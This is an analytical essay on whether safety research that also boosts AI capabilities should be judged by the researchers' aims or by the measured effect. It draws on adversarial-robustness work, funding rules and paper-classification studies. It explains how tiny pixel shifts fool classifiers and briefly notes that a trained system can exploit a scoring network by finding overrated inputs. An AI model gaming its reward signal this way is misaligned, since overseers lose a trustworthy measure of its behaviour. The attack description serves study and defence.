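# Judging Capabilities Spillover by Researcher Motivation or by Technical Effect

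## Robustness, clean accuracy and the two ways of classifying a result

Capabilities spillover is a gain in the general abilities of AI systems that comes from research presented as safety research. "Safety research" can mean work intended to reduce the harm AI systems may do, or work that actually reduces it. "Capabilities research" can likewise mean work intended to make AI systems better at tasks in general, or work that actually does so. Usually nobody needs to choose between the two meanings, but sometimes a method does something other than what the researchers intended, and people disagree about how to label the result.

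Image classifiers, programs that give a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "7" or "Persian cat", provide an early and simple case. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, studied how tiny deliberate changes to a picture can fool these programs, and how training can make them harder to fool. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, training on altered digits cut the error rate on such digits from 89.4% to 17.9% for the kind of network they used. This kind of training also made the network better at reading ordinary digits. In a first, smaller version, error on unaltered test images fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes in 10,000 digits.

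Is that safety research? Defence against attack sounds like safety. Reading digits more accurately is what everybody else in the field was trying to do. (The three authors seem to have wanted both, and in their abstract they reported the drop in ordinary error, not the gain in resistance.)

### Ordinary, attacked and corrupted images

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. For a classifier $f$ and a randomly chosen test image $x$ with true label $y$, it is the probability that $f(x)=y$.

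An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a method for making one that takes little computation. It uses the loss, the number that measures how wrong a network's answer is during training. Anyone with access to the network's internals can compute whether brightening or darkening each pixel slightly would raise the loss. The method shifts every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises it. Each shift has little effect alone, but the effects add up. In a linear unit with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the output moves by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels. Shifting the pixels of a photograph by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time.

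Robustness is how well a model keeps working on inputs that are attacked, corrupted or unlike its training data. These are different things to ask of a model. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the difference as one between worst case and average case. Adversarial robustness is the lowest accuracy that an attacker can force using changes below some small size, tailored to that classifier. Corruption robustness is the average accuracy over things that happen to pictures anyway, such as fog, a shaking camera or heavy compression:

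$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(c(x))=y)\,\big]$$

Here $c$ is a corruption from the set $C$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that the test images come from.

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to measure corruption robustness. It applies 15 types of corruption, at five levels of severity, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes. A classifier's score is its error on each type relative to that of AlexNet, an older network, averaged over the 15 types, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. Between AlexNet and the later ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and the corruption score fell from 100 to 76.7. The corruption score improved largely because the newer networks were better at classifying images in general. When Hendrycks and Dietterich computed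 how much error the corruptions added to each network's clean error, they found negligible change in robustness between the older and newer networks, if anything a decline.

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs, with no adversarial perturbations or artificial fog. The team downloaded pictures from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, removed every one that a ResNet-50 recognised, and picked clear images by hand from the rest. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 pictures and kept 80. DenseNet-121, a standard network that wasn't used in the filtering, scored about 2% on the finished set, while ordinary classifiers usually score 90% or more on normal pictures of the same 200 classes. A model that improves on ImageNet-A is better at recognising difficult photographs, which is hard to distinguish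 from being better at vision.

### Adversarial training

The defence in the digit experiment was adversarial training: making adversarial examples while the network trains, and teaching it the right labels for them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the goal as one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

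$L$ is the loss, $\theta$ is the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and $\delta$ is a change to the image. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, for instance all those that shift no pixel by more than a fixed small amount. The inner part of the formula finds the allowed change to a given image that increases the loss the most. The expectation averages this worst-case loss over images, and the outer part finds the weights that make the average as small as possible. In practice, the training program builds each attack in several small steps, moving the image back into the allowed set whenever a step takes it outside. It then updates the weights on the attacked image as if it were an ordinary one. Goodfellow and colleagues had used a version that needed less computation, with a single step per attack and half of the loss still on clean images.

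The formula does not include clean accuracy but affects it in two opposite ways. Because the allowed changes include leaving the image unaltered, the worst-case loss can never be lower than the ordinary loss, so a network with a worst-case loss near zero would also classify ordinary images almost perfectly. On hard images, however, networks do not get close to zero. Mądry and colleagues found that withstanding strong attacks takes a much larger network than classifying ordinary images does, and Goodfellow and colleagues warned that adversarial training makes the fit worse when a model already fits its data poorly.

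The enlarged digit network, by contrast, was big enough to overfit, that is, to learn accidents of its training set. Training on attacked images reduced this overfitting, and ordinary error fell from 1.14% without adversarial training to an average of 0.782% with it. Whether a defence raises clean accuracy therefore depends on the network and the data, and has to be tested. One kind of robustness also doesn't guarantee another, since adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A.

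### How robustness became a branch of safety

Researchers came to treat robustness as a safety problem because classifiers were being put to uses where mistakes have serious consequences. Mądry and colleagues pointed to self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda written at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, listed robustness first among four branches of machine learning safety. The others were monitoring (spotting hazards), alignment (giving systems objectives that match human values) and work on the surroundings in which the systems run, such as computer security.

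Their case rested partly on rare events. A self-driving car has to deal with a stop sign printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer, and in the Flash Crash of 2010 automated trading programs overreacted to unusual market conditions and wiped out a trillion dollars within minutes. Another part concerned attackers, who can alter malware until it gets past a detector. They also tied robustness to alignment. If designers use one neural network to score how well another system serves its users, training that system for a high score rewards it for finding inputs that the scoring network rates too highly. Such inputs work much like adversarial examples, so on this argument, defending image classifiers is practice for a harder problem.

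The agenda defined machine learning safety research by its intention, as work "aimed at" getting more good out of the spread of machine learning, with particular weight on rare and distant dangers. A year later, its first author, Dan Hendrycks, took a different approach with Mantas Mazeika. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) advises safety researchers to measure how their methods affect capabilities as well as safety.

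### The two tests

The motivation test classifies a result by what the researchers were trying to achieve, while the effect test classifies it by how it changes safety and general capabilities.

General capabilities are abilities useful across many tasks, such as prediction, reasoning and planning, as opposed to skill at one application. When improving a safety metric raises general capabilities as a side effect, Hendrycks and Mazeika call that rise a capabilities externality.

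The table below covers results that improve some measure of safety, such as accuracy under attack. It uses a strict form of the effect test, under which a result counts as capabilities research if it raises general capabilities even slightly.

| | Raised general capabilities | Did not raise general capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Authors aimed at safety** | Motivation test: safety. Effect test: capabilities. | Both tests: safety. |
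| **Authors aimed at capabilities** | Both tests: capabilities. | Motivation test: capabilities. Effect test: safety. |

The two tests disagree only when the researchers' aim differs from the technical effect. A defence that also improves the classifier's clean accuracy belongs in the top left cell. The bottom right cell gets less attention. Suppose a team hoping for a higher ImageNet score invents a new way of distorting training images, and clean accuracy does not change but the classifier becomes much more robust to blur and snow. Under the effect test, this is safety work even though the team did not intend it, and it is arguably better safety work than a defence that also improves capabilities.

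On the digits, error on attacked images fell by about 71 percentage points, while error on ordinary images fell by only about a third of a point in the enlarged network. An effect test that weighed one gain against the other could easily classify the paper as safety research. The strict form of the test would not, so people who agree that effects should decide can still classify the same paper differently.

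### Money, credit and the choice of projects

Funders have written both tests into their rules. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster*, a bank of 80 high-end processors that outside researchers can use for free, has supported roughly 100 safety papers. When approving projects, the center applies a strict effect test, excluding work that improves general capabilities and work that improves safety only by improving them. Under the same rules, the center especially welcomes work on the adversarial robustness of language models, so a defence is eligible unless it also improves general capabilities.

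The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics*, written for a 2026 call on the safety of interacting AI agents, uses a motivation test instead. It excludes work aimed primarily at making agents more capable "in the absence of a clear safety motivation".

The National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a $20 million American programme run with the funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, falls somewhere between judging by motivation and judging by technical effect. It excluded proposals that "increase safety primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics". A method that improved both safety and accuracy could still pass if the safety gain did not come mainly from the accuracy gain. Adversarial training would have failed on a separate condition, which excluded work on securing systems against adversaries. The first year's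 $10.9 million went to 11 projects, according to the GRASP Laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, which had a share in two of them. By contrast, adversarial machine learning headed the list of categories when Open Philanthropy offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research in 2025, so a new defence that was ineligible for the first programme could have been eligible for the second.

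How a result is classified also affects who gets credit for safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the term for presenting a gain in capabilities as progress on safety. They worry that a company can train a larger model, see its safety benchmark scores rise, and advertise the rise as safety work. Better benchmarks would help, but in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings. A high score is therefore still weak evidence that anyone has made a system safer.

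The label also affects what people choose to work on. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that many researchers are already advancing general capabilities, so safety researchers should focus on work the rest of the field will not do by default. The AI Safety Book's *Safety and General Capabilities* passes this on to students, advising them to watch for capabilities externalities and favour projects that speed up safety more than capabilities. Someone who accepts the effect test has a reason to drop a promising defence if it keeps raising clean accuracy, while someone who uses only the motivation test has no such reason and can treat the extra accuracy as a bonus.

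### ImageNet accuracy as a measure of capability

The effect test requires a measure of general capabilities. Digit error is a poor one, because a network trained to read digits can do little else. When most of the robustness papers appeared, the main measure in computer vision was accuracy on ImageNet. Research on that benchmark had led to advances in locating and outlining objects, and Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in the ImageNet-A paper that gains on it were highly predictive of gains on many other tasks. Hendrycks and Mazeika named ImageNet accuracy and reward in Atari games as measures that safety researchers should check for side effects. For a vision paper of those years, higher clean accuracy on ImageNet was therefore about the closest thing available to evidence of higher general capabilities.

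The frontier has since moved to language models and agents. Ren and colleagues kept ImageNet accuracy as the capability score for vision models, but for language models they combined twelve benchmarks, including tests of school mathematics, medical questions and common sense, into a single score that captured about 71% of the variation among chat models. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, a funder's research agenda for 2026, still includes robustness to unfamiliar conditions. But it focuses on systems that work with tools, memory and long plans, and an extra half point on ImageNet would be very weak evidence of what those systems can do.

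## Classifying research by the researcher's motivation

Nobody needs an ImageNet score to apply the motivation test, since authors usually explain their purpose on the first page.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a research project belongs to AI safety exactly when it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. They are arguing mainly against people who would limit the field either to catastrophes from future systems or to the methods of safety engineering. The field already includes experiments on spotting unusual inputs and philosophical essays on whether machines would seek power. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think only a shared aim explains why these belong together, since the essays use no engineering and many of the experiments have no special connection to catastrophe. They also allow work with several purposes to belong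 to several fields, so a team that wanted both robustness and accuracy could be doing safety research and capabilities research at once.

### What "motivation" can mean

A team at a technology company might train an image classifier to resist attacks and find that its accuracy on unaltered images rises too. Someone who asks about the team's motivation could mean any of four things.

People who classify research by motivation could mean the private motive, which is each researcher's actual reason for doing the work. The lead author may worry about self-driving cars, a junior colleague may need a publication, and their manager may want a better product. They could also mean the stated aim, which is the purpose given in the abstract, introduction or grant application. They could mean foresight, which is what the team expected to happen, whether or not anybody wanted it. Or they could be going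 by reputation, which is whether the researchers are known as safety people.

The four usually agree, so one word is enough for all of them, but they can differ in ordinary ways. Researchers may write an introduction about misread stop signs after promising their manager a more accurate product. A respected safety group may publish a paper on making training cheaper, and readers may classify it as safety research because of who wrote it.

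### Intended, foreseen and unforeseen gains

An improvement in clean accuracy may be the team's goal, a side effect the team expected, or a surprise. Which of these it is depends partly on when the work was done. After Goodfellow and colleagues reported in 2014 that training on altered images of digits also reduced errors on unaltered ones, anyone repeating the exercise on a similar network could foresee the same side effect.

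The doctrine of double effect is an old ethical principle about this difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it holds that a person may sometimes cause serious harm as an unintended side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. A standard illustration compares a pilot who bombs civilians to break the enemy's resolve with one who bombs a military target, knowing that just as many civilians will die. People who accept the doctrine judge the first pilot's act impermissible and the second's permissible.

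A better image classifier is not a harm in the way a civilian's death is, and Hendrycks and Mazeika hold that greater capabilities can help safety as well as harm it. But if someone does regard a capabilities gain as a harm, the doctrine protects safety researchers less than they might hope, because not intending a harm isn't enough to excuse it. The harm must also be proportionate to the good achieved, and on plausible versions of the doctrine the person must try to keep it small and consider less harmful alternatives. A team that expected its defence to raise general capabilities would have to measure that rise in order to weigh it against the gain in robustness and look for a variant without it.

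Some robustness papers would fail another of the doctrine's conditions, that the good effect must not come about by means of the bad one. If a team makes its classifier more robust mainly by making it more accurate in general, as happened with the newer networks on ImageNet-C, the accuracy gain is the means of improving robustness, so the team can't reasonably call it a side effect. Many cases will be less clear. Philosophers' own examples raise the same problem, because a harm can be so close to the chosen means that it is hard to say whether the person intended it.

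### Why an aim might predict an effect

The case for the motivation test does not have to rest on moral credit. It can be put as an argument about prediction:

1. People know a project's aim before they know its results.
2. The aim steers what the team tunes, measures and follows up.
3. So aims help people predict effects that nobody can measure yet.

The first premise is hard to dispute, at least for stated aims. A funder reading a proposal and a student choosing a thesis topic have no results to look at. Even after publication, some effects take years to appear, such as other people using the method to build a better product.

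Two hypothetical teams illustrate the second premise. Both start by training on attacked images, and both save many versions of their network during training. The team that wants robustness keeps the version that does best under attack, and it accepts losing a point of clean accuracy if stronger training attacks cause that. The team that wants accuracy keeps the version that does best on clean images. It weakens the training attacks until they no longer reduce clean accuracy, and it may never test the finished network against a strong attack. A year later, the first team is probably working on harder attacks and the second on larger datasets. They started with the same idea but ended up with different networks because they were selecting for different things.

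Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has argued that deliberate work on capabilities has a significantly larger externality than safety work that improves them as a by-product. He roughly guessed that if a tenth of researchers worked on safety without worrying about side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%, while adding 10% more people to capabilities work might speed it up by about 3%. These figures rest on his judgement of how crowded the field is and how much computing power matters, and nobody has measured them. But the direction is plausible, since researchers who are trying to advance capabilities usually advance them more than researchers with other aims.

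The argument works best before the results are in. Once a team has reported that ImageNet accuracy rose by two points, readers learn nothing more about that gain from knowing the team's aims. Those aims may still help predict what the team will do next, but other people will do most of the follow-up work and may have different aims. Ren and colleagues describe this happening in research on corrupted images, where early researchers proposed safety metrics that controlled for general capabilities and later researchers drifted towards measures that tracked capabilities more closely.

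It also matters whether motivation means a researcher's immediate aim or their deeper reasons. Christiano thought that where people concerned about safety had plausibly sped up AI, they had done so almost entirely on purpose, above all through OpenAI's training of GPT-3, an early large language model. By his account, some of them expected that work to be a big capabilities advance. Their ultimate reason may have been safety, but their immediate aim was to produce a more capable model, and they succeeded. The argument from prediction therefore supports classifying work by its immediate technical aim, but not by the deeper reasons people had for it.

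Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss an objection that depends on those deeper reasons. A research team may say that because it has "the purest motivations", it must advance capabilities to get ahead of its competitors and build strong AI first. They reply that it is highly doubtful that any team could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. They add that even if one could, racing ahead would not necessarily reduce risk more than putting more resources into safety research.

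Hendrycks and Mazeika can make both replies while accepting that everyone involved means well, because both concern what the extra capabilities will do. A team confident of keeping its lead may not be persuaded, but it now has to defend its plan by arguing about consequences rather than motives.

They give a similar answer to researchers who say they need more capable systems to study some long-term safety problems. Safety researchers, they argue, can study many neglected problems without advancing capabilities, and can rely on the rest of the field to build stronger systems that they can study later.

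### Mixed motives, safety language and famous names

Most research has more than one motive. Goodfellow and his two coauthors seem to have had two. A large company team may have dozens of authors, and there is no agreed way to combine their reasons into one motive for the paper. Asking for the main motive helps a little, but it assumes that one motive mattered more than the others.

Outsiders also have trouble checking a researcher's motivation, because someone who has worried about accidents for years and someone who has learned what reviewers like to read can write the same opening paragraph. Ren and colleagues point out that researchers may describe their work in terms of safety to appeal to grantmakers, even when the advance is mainly in capabilities, and that companies also have reason to present capabilities gains as safety, especially under public pressure or regulatory scrutiny. Stated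 aims become weaker evidence of motivation as more money and goodwill depend on them.

People can game an effect test too, for instance by choosing a benchmark that doesn't detect the side effect. But a sceptic who has the model can run another benchmark, while there is no comparable way to check a researcher's motive.

Ren and colleagues also describe "safety by association", in which people often label research as relevant to safety by default when it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher. They write that this happens even when the work is "one reframing and a new author list away" from looking like an ordinary capabilities paper. In their view, the decision about whether an area counts as safety is often "sociological rather than scientific".

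They give no count of how often this happens, so it is best read as an observation by people who know the field. Some indirect evidence suggests that readers could sort papers by author. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either the safety community or the ethics community. Readers can therefore tell a good deal from an author list about which community a paper comes from. But the map leaves out ordinary capabilities research, so it can't show whether capabilities papers pass as safety because of who wrote them.

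Reputation is somewhat useful as a shortcut, because a group that has spent ten years on defences against attack will probably keep working on them. But classifying a particular result by reputation is unfair to newcomers, and it protects well-known groups from the scrutiny that an unknown laboratory would get for the same paper.

### How recent reviews select safety papers

Several groups have recently had to sort hundreds or thousands of papers and needed written rules to do it, and some of them classified papers by their stated aims.

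Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) classified research by motivation most directly, in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They gathered 2,666 papers from two databases and another 117 by looking for work related to influential papers, then cut the collection to 383. They excluded papers on three grounds, one of which was that the authors' stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms.

A lot of fairly ordinary machine learning passed this filter. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, including low classification performance and failure to generalise from badly labelled data. People with no particular interest in safety also work on these problems. A rule based on stated motivation can therefore include or exclude such a paper depending on how it is introduced.

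Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, studied how little attention safety research gives to racial harm, and used a more elaborate procedure to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. A language model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A second model then scored whether the safety or ethics papers treated that concern as a side note, as one of several equal goals, or as the primary goal. Silva calls this step the "motivation gate" and used it to remove papers that treated the concern as a side note. It kept 2,182 of the 3,172 papers first classified as safety.

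Silva then repeated both steps on samples of the papers with a model from a different developer. The two sets of labels agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics, and 85% of the time on the motivation gate. Because about 77% of papers pass the gate, the labels would often agree on it by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.89 for the first question and only 0.46 for the gate.

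Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one answer is much more common than the other. On a measure designed to avoid that problem, agreement on the gate was 0.79. One of the study's authors also read the 34 papers on which the models had disagreed about the gate, and agreed with the study's labels on 29. So the gate has some value. But even though it concerns only the aim visible in an abstract, it was clearly harder to apply than the question of topic, and private motives would be even harder to judge.

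Silva's procedure can also override a paper's stated aims. Under a fixed rule, work on adversarial robustness counts as reliability research when it concerns narrow vision models and as safety research when it concerns language models or agents. Silva separated the two to keep general improvements in reliability from counting as safety. A paper on defending a digit classifier would therefore count as reliability research, even if it was sincerely meant to prevent harm.

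Other groups classify papers by subject, not motive. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers, filtered them by keyword, and told a language model to keep those whose main topic and primary contribution were in safety or ethics. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions by hand and agreed with each other on 111. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities. The paper uses a language model to identify 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research and sorts those into eight categories.

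The Emerging Technology Observatory also classifies research by its main subject matter. Under its definition, a short "impact assessment" in an otherwise irrelevant article does not make the article safety research. This excludes papers whose only safety content is a paragraph of concern, which takes little effort to add.

Classifying papers by subject doesn't produce agreement, however. Silva's collection included 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety. In the first step, Silva assigned only 27.3% of these to safety, with 31.0% going to reliability and 32.1% to general machine learning. Much of the disagreement is over robustness and related work, which Roytburg and Miller counted as safety and Silva mostly did not. Both studies classified papers from their titles and abstracts, so neither could account for whether a method had made models more capable.

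### Two papers with the same tables

Suppose that two teams who have never met publish the same training method, with the same code and the same tables. In both papers, accuracy under attack rises by twenty points and clean accuracy by two. The first team writes an introduction about preventing accidents with medical scanners. The second team writes about reaching the top of the ImageNet rankings. Both are sincere. (Real pairs of papers can come close to this.)

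Anyone who classifies by stated aim or private motive has to call the first paper safety research and the second capabilities research. The other meanings of "motivation" give different answers:

| "Motivation" taken as | Where an outsider would look | How the two papers are classified |
|---|---|---|
| Private motive | Interviews, private messages, guesswork | Differently, because the teams wanted different things |
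| Stated aim | Abstract, introduction, grant application | Differently, and the other way round if the teams swap introductions |
| Foresight | Earlier results and the teams' own tables | The same, because both teams had seen accuracy rise before publishing |
| Reputation | The list of authors | According to who the authors are, whatever they wrote |

Foresight differs from other aspects of motivation because classifying research by what the researchers foresaw at publication comes close to classifying it by effect, at least for the effects they measured. The teams may have had quite different expectations when they began, but by publication both knew from their results that the method raised clean accuracy.

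A defender of the motivation test can accept, for some purposes, that two identical methods belong to different kinds of research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define the field in terms of research projects, and a project includes more than its latest paper. The teams will probably do different things next year, so a funder who cares about accidents has a reason to prefer the first team. It is also not strange to describe the same outward result differently depending on what people were trying to do, and anyone who accepts the usual verdict on the two bomber pilots already does this.

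Motivation is much harder to accept as a way to classify the method. Both teams' code produces the same classifier, so if the extra two points are a reason to hesitate before releasing it, that reason applies to both teams. If labels follow stated aims, swapping the two papers' introductions would also swap their labels, even though the methods stayed the same.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use a very similar example against people who would limit AI safety to future catastrophes. Two papers could report similar experiments, but only one might describe its contribution in terms of future systems. They object that the researchers who do so will be the ones who already accept the narrow view of the field, and that this kind of gatekeeping is likely to make the field worse at reducing harm.

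A critic could use the same example against their own definition, since a sentence about preventing harm is as easy to add as one about future systems. Their partial answer is that people in the field should set priorities by how much each project can be expected to reduce harm. A project's aim then determines whether it belongs to the field, and its expected effect determines how much support it deserves. This is sensible, but it gives the aim a rather small role. A safety project with a large capabilities spillover would still count as safety research, and the argument over whether to fund it would be about effects.

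### Judging researchers and judging results

These disputes get heated partly because people treat the label as a judgment of the person doing the research. TW123, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed this in arguments about whether the big AI companies were doing real alignment work or just capabilities work. TW123 suggested that people are often really asking, roughly, whether someone is a good person for doing the research.

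TW123 proposed asking instead whether the research has a chance of reducing existential risk from AI, after counting any harm from faster progress, and whether outside forces such as the market, the government or social status already reward it enough. Neither question requires knowing the researcher's motives, although the second requires guessing what would have happened anyway. For example, a defence that every car manufacturer would pay for might reduce existential risk, but the market might already reward it enough.

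A researcher's conduct and a method's effects can deserve opposite judgments. A team that had good reason to expect its defence to lower clean accuracy did nothing wrong if careful tests then showed that the defence raised it. Another team might try to top a leaderboard, fail, and discover an excellent defence by accident. That defence protects people just as well, even though the team showed no special concern for safety. When assigning blame, what a team could foresee usually matters more than what it hoped for, because a team that knew about a large side effect and kept quiet is more to blame than one that had no way of knowing.

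Mixing the two judgements also makes motives harder to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Joshua Knobe showing that people are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. If this carries over to research papers, critics who dislike a capabilities gain will tend to think the laboratory intended it, while people who don't mind the gain will tend to see it as a by-product. Under the motivation test, those impressions would directly affect how the paper is classified.

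It is therefore safer to establish what a method did before asking what the researchers wanted. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise measuring general capabilities alongside safety, which takes a well-meaning team very little effort and means readers don't have to take its good intentions on trust.

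## Capabilities externalities: classifying research by its effect

The advice to measure capabilities alongside safety comes from an older argument about the order in which people develop technologies. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom surveyed how humanity could go extinct or permanently ruin its prospects. He doubted that governments could stop people from developing a technology with large commercial potential, because a ban would have to hold across many independent powers, and with some technologies a single breach could be fatal. But he thought people could influence how fast each technology arrives, and perhaps which arrives first.

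Bostrom used the term differential technological development for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biology, that would mean getting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors early, and biological weapons as late as possible. This sorts technologies by effect, since a vaccine counts as a technology to speed up even if the company making it only wants money. But even this early version depended slightly on who did the work, because Bostrom called work that helps attackers and defenders equally "neutral from a security perspective" unless responsible countries did it, which he counted as an advantage.

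Sorting technologies this way is harder than it sounds. Bostrom himself put superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to speed up. He argued that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would help with other risks, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people would now agree, and wonders how far such judgments depend on which risks people happen to be discussing. He also cites Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, which looks defensive but which many analysts thought would make an American first strike more likely. Nielsen easily classifies flame-retardant building materials, but he finds the idea hardest to apply to the long-run effects of new technologies, which is what people mainly want it for.

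In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), Muehlhauser and Salamon recommended ways to make a controlled leap to superhuman AI more likely relative to an uncontrolled one. They also extended Bostrom's idea from technologies to knowledge and argued for differential intellectual progress, which means prioritizing intellectual progress that reduces risk over intellectual progress that increases it. Ten years later, Hendrycks and Mazeika cited Bostrom in urging safety researchers to improve safety "differentially", and proposed a way to check this in an ordinary machine learning paper.

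### Models A, B and C

Hendrycks and Mazeika explain their proposal with a diagram of three models. Model A is the researcher's starting point. Model B does better than A on a safety metric and has the same general capabilities. Model C does better than A on both.

Suppose A labels 40% of attacked photographs correctly and 76% of unaltered ones, B labels 50% and 76%, and C labels 50% and 79%. Someone who looks only at accuracy under attack cannot tell B from C.

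Hendrycks and Mazeika think B more clearly improves safety. C's extra three points of clean accuracy are a capabilities externality. They object that C fails to improve the balance between safety and capabilities and that its overall effect on safety is less clear, but they do not conclude that C is dangerous.

They define general capabilities in terms of typical tasks and environments, rather than every task a mathematician could define. This is because, under the "no free lunch" theorem, no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems.

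Hendrycks gives a longer list elsewhere that includes prediction, classification, planning, optimisation and data compression, but also efficiency, helpfulness, following clear instructions and internet access. He contrasts these with being honest, transparent or averse to power.

Some entries on that list determine how disputed research is classified. If helpfulness is a general capability, then much of the work that makes chatbots useful and obedient counts as capabilities research, even when the researchers consider it alignment. Hendrycks and Mazeika defend this by pointing out that users prefer smarter models. Training a model on what users like in summaries, answers and code can therefore amount to making it smarter. If efficiency is a general capability, a more efficient way to train robust classifiers could count as a capabilities gain even though the finished classifiers are no better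 at any task.

To find out whether they have built something like B or something like C, researchers should take two measurements:

1. They measure how much the method improves the safety goal, for instance accuracy under attack.
2. They measure what the method does to something that tends to rise and fall with general capabilities, such as ImageNet accuracy.

Researchers who measure both safety and general capabilities can judge whether the balance between them has improved. More cautious researchers can also report whether the safety gain is roughly independent of general capabilities.

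The second measurement covers more than the model in the paper, because Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to check whether the method "can be used to increase general capabilities". A team could tune its defence so that clean accuracy doesn't change, and report an improvement like B's. Another team could then retune the same method for accuracy and get C. Someone has to try retuning the method to find out, and a team that wants its work to count as safety research has little reason to try very hard.

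When a safety goal tends to bring capabilities with it, Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest narrowing the goal. Their example is truthfulness, which can mean making a model more accurate, better calibrated (so that its confidence matches how often it is right) or more honest (so that what it reports matches what it internally represents). Raising accuracy advances general capabilities, so they recommend working on calibration and honesty. Robustness researchers can narrow their goals in a similar way. Hendrycks and Dietterich did this when they measured how much corrupting photographs raised each network's error above its error on clean ones.

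### Capability gains that improve safety

The case for judging safety research this way has two premises and a conclusion:

1. More general capability has mixed effects on safety.
2. Some gains on safety metrics are only gains in general capability.
3. So a result counts as safety progress only if it improves safety by more than the ordinary advance of capabilities would have done.

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that greater intelligence has mixed effects because it can help a model avoid failures, but can also help it act destructively or serve a malicious user. They borrow a distinction from moral philosophy between intellectual and moral virtues, under which an agent can be knowledgeable and quick-witted without being honest or kind.

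Christiano distinguishes two kinds of harm that this argument treats as one. The first comes from mistakes, and more capable systems are safer in this respect because they are less likely to crash a car or misread a military situation. The second, which concerns him most, comes from systems that are trying to cause harm. That risk depends on how safe AI systems are by the time they reach a given level of capability, and reaching that level sooner does not help.

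Given this distinction, the premise does not fit the models in most robustness papers very well. A classifier that reads road signs has no goals, and reading more signs correctly makes the car safer. The mixed effects come from how people later use the method, for instance if it also works on more general systems or on weapons. So the premise is more convincing about training methods than about the classifiers that researchers test them on.

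Research with a mixed effect could still be good on balance, so Hendrycks and Mazeika's argument for avoiding it also depends on their point that the rest of the field is already advancing capabilities.

It is easier to show that some safety gains are only capability gains. Pretraining means training a network on a large general dataset before its real task, and self-supervised learning means learning from data without human labels. Researchers developed both mainly to make models more capable, but both also improved scores on measures of robustness and of detecting unusual inputs. In a series of posts on what they called pragmatic AI safety, Hendrycks and a co-author wrote that scores on safety metrics often rise with accuracy, so research done with a safety goal might be indistinguishable from research done with a capabilities goal if it only moves a model along the existing trend.

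A safety gain that comes only from a general improvement in capabilities is still real. For example, a car's camera system may miss fewer pedestrians because it has become more accurate in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that the rest of the field was going to produce this gain anyway, so safety researchers added little by producing it themselves.

This makes the conclusion depend on what would have happened by default, which affects both credit and blame. Suppose other researchers would have found the same accuracy gain a year later. The safety team then deserves little credit for the safety improvement that came with the gain, but it also brought the extra capability forward by only a year. A critic cannot consistently say that the gain would have happened anyway and that publishing it did enormous damage.

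*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post from the AI company Conjecture, warns against taking too much comfort from this. If every alignment researcher reasoned that others would soon do the same work, the small accelerations would add up. That is true, but people dispute how large the total would be.

Even if the whole argument succeeds, it does not settle what to do about a method that raises accuracy and improves robustness by far more than the accuracy gain would predict. Such a method improves safety more than would happen by default, but it also has a capabilities externality.

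### Side effects and aims

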